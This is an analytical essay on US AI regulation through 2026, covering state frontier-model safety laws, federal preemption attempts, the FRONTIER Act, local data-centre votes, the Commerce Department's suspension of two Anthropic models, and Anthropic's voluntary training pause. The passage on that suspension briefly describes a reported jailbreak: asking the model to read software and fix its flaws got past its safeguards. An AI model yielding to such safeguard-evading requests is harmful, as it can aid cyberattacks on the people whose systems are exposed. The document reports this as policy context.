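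Dodd-Frank's consumer provisions remained law, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did much less to enforce them. Restrictions on lenders have little effect if nobody investigates the lenders, whereas a permissive default needs no staff. The gridlock that made the bureau hard to abolish also makes it hard for Congress to force a hostile director to use the bureau's powers.

States can make up for some of the lost federal enforcement because Dodd-Frank restored their authority over lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Capital One in January 2025, accusing the bank of misleading customers about interest on their savings, and dropped the case six weeks later. New York's attorney general brought a similar suit in May.

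## Artificial intelligence rules in the United States

Congress has passed no general law on artificial intelligence, so the states have written most of the rules. The statutory default is permissive, because no federal statute requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases an AI model. Customers can still sue over a harmful product, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive people. The administration has also applied export controls to models, and a June 2026 order set up voluntary reviews of new ones.

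Federal law also lets states regulate AI unless Congress preempts them, so a deadlocked Congress leaves both companies and state legislatures free to act. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

### Three safety bills and two governors

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The developer would have judged that risk itself,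 without needing an official's approval for the release, and the state's attorney general could have sued if the developer had been careless.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. In August 2024 the Assembly's appropriations committee removed a proposed agency for advanced models and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the state Senate agreed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

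An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor for more than forty years. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, but none of them could veto it, so they had to persuade someone who could.

Wiener came back in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the first. Its main duties apply to companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced kind, and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model at release, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within fifteen days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement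 and does not forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Late in the session, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they assess their own models, but no state agency can use it to refuse a release. *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor*, an article from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, overstates the law's reach when it calls SB 53 "scaled-back but still problematic" on the grounds that it lets state agencies decide whether new AI products are safe.

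New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul used her veto power to bargain. New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to amend it, and Hochul signed this one in December 2025 on terms that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the bar on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a stricter rule than California's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them from January 2027.

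In all three cases the governor was the most lenient veto player, and the laws that passed were roughly the strictest that the governor would sign. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes the same sequence in other states, where governors vetoed or derailed broad bills and legislators returned with more targeted ones.

Hirsch and Shotts's model suggests that a veto can also make drafters improve a proposal. There is some sign of this in California, where Newsom commissioned a report from academic experts after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 drew on that report. But SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 did, and it is too early to know whether disclosure prevents accidents.

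But a governor's veto covers only one state. Illinois legislators passed another bill on the largest models, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Companies that wanted to stop all such laws at once had to go to Congress.

### Preemption in Congress

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came in the 2025 budget bill, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. The House version, which passed by one vote in May, banned enforcement of most state and local AI laws for ten years. Budget rules exclude provisions that have little to do with federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband funds. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where state law protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year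 version with exceptions but then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was, because senators who know they have lost often join the winning side. R Street says it narrowly failed. But the filibuster cannot explain the result, because the bill was exempt from it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the moratorium seems to have lacked even a simple majority.

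The next attempt is a better example of gridlock. In November 2025, Republican leaders in the House tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which needs sixty votes to get through the Senate. President Trump endorsed the plan. Quinlan reports that Brian Schatz, a Democrat on the Senate committee responsible for technology, called it a "poison pill". Members of the House opposed including any such moratorium in a letter published by the Office of Representative Matsui (2025). Negotiators left the ban out in December. A minority of senators could have blocked the defence bill over it, despite support from the president and House leaders, although some Republicans also disliked the idea.

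Blackburn, an opponent of the moratorium, had objected to removing state laws with nothing to replace them. In March 2026 she released a draft bill that would preempt state laws that conflict with it, but would also set federal rules on child safety, consumer protection and copyright. A combined bill might win votes that a moratorium alone could not.

Such bills are slow to write and easy to attack. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026). Congress had still not passed a law preempting state AI rules by the end of November.

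### Preemption without Congress

On 11 December 2025, soon after the defence-bill attempt failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so it directed federal agencies to put pressure on the states.

The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they had paid to build networks. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard that would displace state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal law against deception overrides state rules.

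Most of this went slowly. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reported in June that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department had not published its list, and the Federal Communications Commission could not start until it did. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, also pointed out that a lawsuit can challenge only one law at a time and must show that the law is invalid.

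The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026 that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but had no legal force. In July the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the statement would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already replaced that act when the FTC voted.

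The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the agency has some authority, a policy statement only announces its opinion, which judges need not accept. By contrast, the bank regulator that overrode state mortgage laws in 2004 had issued a binding regulation.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* describes how the administration also put direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. A president cannot veto a state bill, but a governor or legislative leader of the same party may block it on the president's behalf. New York's governor, a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

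### How Colorado replaced its own law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or similar things. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses would also have to assess the systems' effects, tell people when AI was involved in a decision against them, and offer an appeal. The act was due to take effect in February 2026. When Polis signed it, he said he had reservations and wanted legislators to improve it before then.

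A bill to amend the act failed in May 2025. At a special session that August, legislators still could not agree on the act's substance and only postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to block the act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day not to enforce the act for the time being. Jung writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days later, while Broadband Breakfast says Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits. Both accounts can be true if the court only paused enforcement, as the attorney general had already agreed to do, without deciding whether the act was valid.

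On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The original act, enacted two years earlier, had never taken effect.

Colorado's replacement of its artificial intelligence act complicates the belief that enacted rules are hard to undo. That belief assumes that some veto player prefers the existing rule. In Colorado, Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, and the governor had doubts about the old act from the start. Legislators who wanted to keep it could not stop the replacement in either chamber.

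The act also had few people to defend it. Policies gain supporters when people come to rely on them, but no rejected job applicant had ever won an appeal under this one, and no profession had grown up to carry out its assessments. A long delay before a rule takes effect lets businesses prepare, but it also gives opponents time to repeal it before anyone benefits.

The lawsuits may also have changed what legislators expected to happen if they did nothing. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, having no law is 0, the replacement is 30 and the original act is 60, and that a legislator likes 60 best. As in the earlier examples, the legislator's loss is the square of the distance from that point. The replacement gives a certain loss of 900. Keeping the original gives a loss of 0 if it survives in court and 3,600 if it doesn't, assuming the legislature could not pass another law afterwards. The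 legislator will then vote for the replacement if the chance of defeat in court is above 25 per cent. An unsuccessful lawsuit can therefore still weaken a rule, because even the rule's supporters may prefer a weaker law that is safe from challenge.

The lawsuits probably sped up a change that was likely anyway. Colorado's politicians had been trying to revise the act for most of its existence, and another deadline was approaching.

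### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws Trahan's office expected the draft to displace, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized".

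Few people besides its sponsors liked the draft bill. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. The trade group NetChoice worried that audits would expose companies' trade secrets, and two union presidents gave the bill a "hard no". Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling.

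On 23 July the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and add duties as developers get larger:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
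|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Also register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Also keep an outside verifier with continuous access |

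The audits make this stricter than SB 53 in some respects. The verifier, which the government would license, checks whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A catastrophe means at least fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident involving certain weapons, crimes or loss of control. A developer that breaks these duties can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

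The default would remain permissive, because a company would not need the verifier's approval to release a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding. Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. The Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar burden with old chemicals, but the secretary could act first and defend the decision later.

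The emergency order would also become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that a single procedure might be better because, in a recent intervention, the government improvised with legally doubtful powers and gave the affected company no due process. But other agencies could no longer act if the secretary did not see the danger or did not want to stop the company.

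The bill is also exposed to policy drift. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for coverage but, according to the summary, could not lower them. If engineers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the law would not cover those models unless Congress passed another act. An agency that can only raise the thresholds protects against drift much less than the agency in Callander and Krehbiel's model, which could offset change in either direction.

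States might not be allowed to fill that gap. The bill's preemption clause would stop them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States would keep their general laws, protections for children, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and control over their own purchasing. The summary doesn't include an expiry date, whereas the June draft had a three-year limit. If the preemption were permanent, anyone with a veto in Congress could block its repeal.

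### Trahan's case for a floor

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised plan that calls for floor preemption, which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than federal law. Health campaigners wanted the same arrangement for smoking rules, and Congress adopted a version of it for consumer lending in 2010.

A federal floor, meaning minimum rules that states can exceed, keeps the advantage of having many states that can act separately. If the federal rules turned out to be too lenient, or an industry-friendly administration stopped updating them, California could still pass stricter ones. A mistake by Congress would also do less harm, which matters for a technology that changes faster than Congress legislates.

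But a floor gives the industry much less in return for accepting federal rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Under a floor, companies would face federal duties plus whatever the strictest states added. The chemical industry accepted stronger federal powers in 2016 partly because it got limits on future state restrictions. AI companies would have no such reason to support a floor, and Republicans who backed the July bill may not back the new version.

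Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose the federal act required yearly audits and incident reports within 72 hours, while a state law required reports within 24 hours but no audits. A judge could compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole, and a company that disliked the state's deadline would have a reason to sue either way.

### The veto players from January 2027

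Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on 3 January. Unpassed bills lapse then, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, estimates in a letter that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). That would leave Democrats four votes short of ending a filibuster and, if every senator votes, eleven short of overriding a presidential veto.

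In the old Congress, the 53 Republican senators needed at least seven Democrats to pass an ordinary bill. A federal AI law needed the president's support and a good number of votes from both parties before the election, and still will. The range of laws that cannot change may therefore be about as wide as before. The election mainly changed the agenda setter, since Democrats will now decide which AI bills reach a vote, as Republicans did before.

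All these vetoes apply formally to any bill. The table shows who is likely to use them against two very different ones.

| Who could block it | A strict safety law | A law that only preempts the states |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic leaders in the House and Senate | Unlikely to | Likely to |
| Forty-one senators | Republicans could | Democrats could |
| President Trump | Likely to, unless he gets something in return | Would probably sign |
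| Federal courts | Could strike down parts of it | Could read it narrowly |

The president has demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any bill that puts strict requirements on companies. If he signed a safety law without preemption, he would be accepting something he dislikes without getting the single standard he wants. He might sign a law that combined safety requirements with preemption, if Democrats were willing to write it.

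Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes a split between Democrats who favour compromise and those who want sweeping regulation. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Jung, and its co-chair Valerie Foushee denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Floor preemption is probably the version most acceptable to Democrats, but it also offers the president the least.

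The Senate majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor. Trent Lott used that position to hold back tobacco regulation in 2000. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer for the job. He has promised to move bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Hickenlooper wants the next leader to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Even if the leader brings such bills to a vote, they still lack the Republican votes needed to pass.

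Congress can investigate technology companies without the president's approval. Committees with Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have been collecting the inquiries into these companies that members have announced. An investigation cannot restrict a model, but it may reveal a hazard that makes a veto harder to defend.

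State officials cannot veto a federal law, even one that takes away their powers. They have to work through Congress, and more than 260 state legislators and many attorneys general publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium. Governors remain the main veto players over state safety laws.

### What a patchwork costs, and what preemption removes

The industry complains that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow and that the strictest state in effect governs everyone. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so it cannot easily obey California's law only in California. San Luis Obispo's ban on smoking in bars, by contrast, did not affect bars in Ohio. R Street argues that all American technology companies are in effect subject to California's laws, so one governor's decisions on which bills to sign set the pace for the whole country. Companies and voters elsewhere have no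 say in what California passes.

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. S&P Global (2025) reports that the group calculated a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The figure deserves little weight because the group's members stand to gain from the pause, and because it depends on assumptions about how strict future state laws would have been and how far they would have held back the use of AI.

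The burden of complying with many state laws depends more on how much they differ than on how many there are. New York's governor deliberately brought the RAISE Act close to SB 53, so a company that has written a safety framework for one state has done much of the work for the other. The patchwork is a more serious problem for laws like Colorado's, which apply to thousands of ordinary employers, landlords and lenders. The FRONTIER Act would preempt laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act but largely leave laws like Colorado's in place, so it would give the least relief to the businesses with the strongest complaint.

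Critics see preemption as deregulation. EPIC called the March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", and its executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), which argues against both approaches.

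This criticism fits the 2025 moratorium well. The moratorium would have removed state rules for ten years without replacing them with federal ones, and the same gridlock that had kept Congress from regulating AI would then have left the market unregulated. Congress did something similar for derivatives in 2000. The criticism fits the FRONTIER Act less well, since the act would replace state laws based mainly on disclosure with audits and a power to stop a model, and companies might well prefer the state laws.

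The bill's effect would depend heavily on enforcement. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said of the June draft that, without federal workers to pursue violations, "it's just words on paper". An administration can quickly empty an agency even if it cannot repeal the agency's statute, as has happened in consumer finance. Both versions of the bill let state attorneys general seek penalties, which would help if federal officials did nothing. But the Washington Examiner reports that, under the June draft, the federal government could freeze a state's lawsuit at any time by filing its own. An administration that wanted to protect a company could then take over the case and pursue it weakly.

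## Local approvals, executive orders and company pauses in AI

American companies can train and release AI models without a licence, but there are still ways to stop a model. A town can refuse to let a company build a data centre, which houses the computers that train and run models. Federal officials can restrict who may use a finished model, and the company's managers can decide not to train the next one.

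### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

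Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance and two other towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while Granville, Piqua and three others banned all data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre now operating, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment. A 25-megawatt limit rules out sites close to that size but allows much smaller ones.

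Somebody had to put each measure on the ballot, so the places that voted were probably the ones where opponents were best organised. The results therefore don't mean that nearly every American town would refuse a data centre. But opposition goes well beyond the places that voted. Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

The measures also vary considerably in force. In June, 88 per cent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban that only another popular vote can reverse, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that the ban stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build. Some of the questions in Illinois, by contrast, were only advisory. Route Fifty's *Data centers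 hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes an April vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on requiring voter approval for special tax districts worth more than $10 million, which can help to finance data centres. Two thirds voted in favour. Such a vote could not stop the 1.3-gigawatt data centre already under construction there for Oracle and OpenAI, and developers can still build without the subsidy.

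### Do refusals reduce computing capacity or move it?

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Most of the $64 billion was for projects that were delayed rather than blocked. These figures also overstate the capacity lost, because developers can build elsewhere when a town rejects them.

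A developer can sometimes keep its site after a local veto. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and changed the design to use air cooling and much less water. The council's veto seems to have improved the project from the neighbours' point of view without stopping it.

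Each town can veto only its own site, so a company needs just one willing town. If ten towns have suitable land and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is still 89 per cent. A data centre is also easier to relocate than a nuclear reactor, because it can serve customers on another continent. Refusals would matter more if towns copied one another or if whole states acted. Campaigners in Ohio have sought a constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts statewide. Under the federal halt that Senator Sanders proposed, companies could build only abroad.

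So far there is little sign that local campaigns have slowed the overall growth of AI computing power. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold, but the slowdown began before most of the local campaigns. The data stop in mid-2026, so they don't cover any effect of the November votes.

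At this rate of growth, refusals would have to remove a great deal of capacity to cause much delay. If they permanently removed a tenth of all new capacity worldwide, the industry would reach any given level of quarterly growth about six weeks late. Removing half would delay it by nine months. An individual company could suffer more, since losing a site it had counted on might delay a particular model.

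Local vetoes are also poorly aimed at the dangers of AI, so if they do slow dangerous AI, it will mostly be as a side effect. Voters worry about electricity bills, water, noise and air pollution, which a developer can reduce without making its models any safer. A town that refuses a data centre remains just as exposed to a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

### The June order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns finished or nearly finished models. It directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The framework would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some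 in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered. The order also says nothing in this part authorises "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models.

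### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export control law, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the latter of which had been on sale for three days. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Anthropic did so, although it disagreed with the decision.

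The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, new releases of frontier models would essentially stop. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge.

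On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed an export licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers had access again by the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that the company had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government.

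While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and released a limited preview on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company hoped that cooperating would lead to a general release within weeks. The administration gave its approval on 8 July.

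### Licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard a model must meet, and decides who may have it early and when the company may release it to the public. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

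"Licensing" fairly describes how the companies behaved, although the process was less orderly than the word suggests. Developers of the most capable models have reason to act as if they needed official permission, but only while officials seem willing to intervene. A president who lost interest could restore the permissive default without announcing it.

The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August and declined to publish it, so a company may have to satisfy a standard that its customers, and perhaps members of Congress, cannot read. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute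 tested Fable's safeguards before its launch.

### The gains and dangers of a fast veto

The restriction on Anthropic took effect faster than any other product restriction in the cases so far. The Commerce Department imposed it without needing anyone else's consent, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years on an asbestos rule that a court then mostly threw out. Commerce could act quickly because Congress had already delegated the power. The 2018 export control statute also exempts decisions made under it from public comment and most judicial review.

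This counts somewhat against the claim that many veto points slow a dangerous technology. One official with a veto over a product can be enough to restrict it, and letting other officials overrule that veto would have made the restriction slower and less certain. But he could also lift the restriction as easily as he had imposed it.

Speed is valuable if a model turns out to be dangerous after its release. Anthropic ran Fable on computers it controlled and could switch it off within hours. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy and no order can retrieve them all. To prevent this, the government has to act before release, when it knows less about how people will use the model.

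A false alarm can be expensive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), observes that developers recover much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up 15 per cent of it. Customers who had built products around the model also lose it without warning.

The more serious danger is abuse. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". That dispute doesn't prove the June directive was retaliation, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the directive may have been legitimate. But when the standard is secret, it is hard to tell a safety measure from a punishment. An administration could also approve one company's model and delay a rival's, or give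 a political ally early access as a "trusted partner".

The think tank wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. Such checks need not slow the first response much if they apply after a short emergency order. They could end a mistaken order sooner, but a court might also lift the restriction on a dangerous model because the evidence was still incomplete.

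Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would extend the power to training and to a company's internal use of its models. Lifland (2026) agrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so poor. Internal use matters because developers increasingly use their best models for AI research. The voluntary framework concerns release to outsiders, so a company could wait 30 days to release a model while using it to build the next one.

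### A six-week delay

Until Congress gives officials such a power, companies will mostly make their own decisions about internal training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

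Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei would like the law to require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days at first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, modelled the effects. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, or far more capable than people.

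| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research |

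Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low and describes the group's estimates for waiting periods as highly uncertain. The two sets of estimates also rely on the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The ranking is more credible than the numbers. A waiting period has more effect than a single delay because it applies to every new AI model and slows the use of AI to improve AI. During the wait, though, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

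### Why one company's pause delays so little

The six-week delay is similar, because Anthropic postponed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas on smaller models and apply what they learn to the run when it starts in January. The company can also use the computers for other work until then.

Competition limits the effect further. Suppose that three companies would develop a dangerous capability after 300, 330 and 390 days. If the leader stopped all work for 42 days, it would finish on day 342, but the second company would finish on day 330, so the capability would arrive only 30 days later than without the pause. If only the second company paused, there would be no delay. A pause by one company can't delay the first arrival by more than that company's lead, whereas a pause by all three would delay it by the full 42 days.

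A partial pause gains less time. If the leader's continuing research made up for four fifths of the lost progress, its 42-day pause would set it back about 8 days. If there were only an even chance that the pausing company was in the lead, the expected gain would be about 4 days. These numbers are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model works differently, but they illustrate how a six-week pause can gain only a few days. Each developer can veto only its own model, so the least cautious one can decide the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse.

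The pause may still set the company back. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, losing the full six weeks would cut it by nearly half.

### Why Anthropic paused anyway

Judging the pause by the number of days it adds misses much of its possible value, because postponing dangerous AI was not its main purpose. If Anthropic makes its weights harder to steal, it reduces the chance that a less careful group gets the model, even if the company trains it only slightly later. Better alignment would also make the model safer whenever it arrived. It is too early to know how much safer the next model will be.

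Amodei also hopes to influence competitors through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice as a result. He gives no data, and he has an interest in believing this. He also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encouraged developers to bring in outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, after Anthropic had committed to doing so. Anthropic's example may have contributed, or all the parties may have been responding to the same worries.

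He rejects a complete stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that this was not possible.

Critics think the voluntary steps are far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but they estimate that even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

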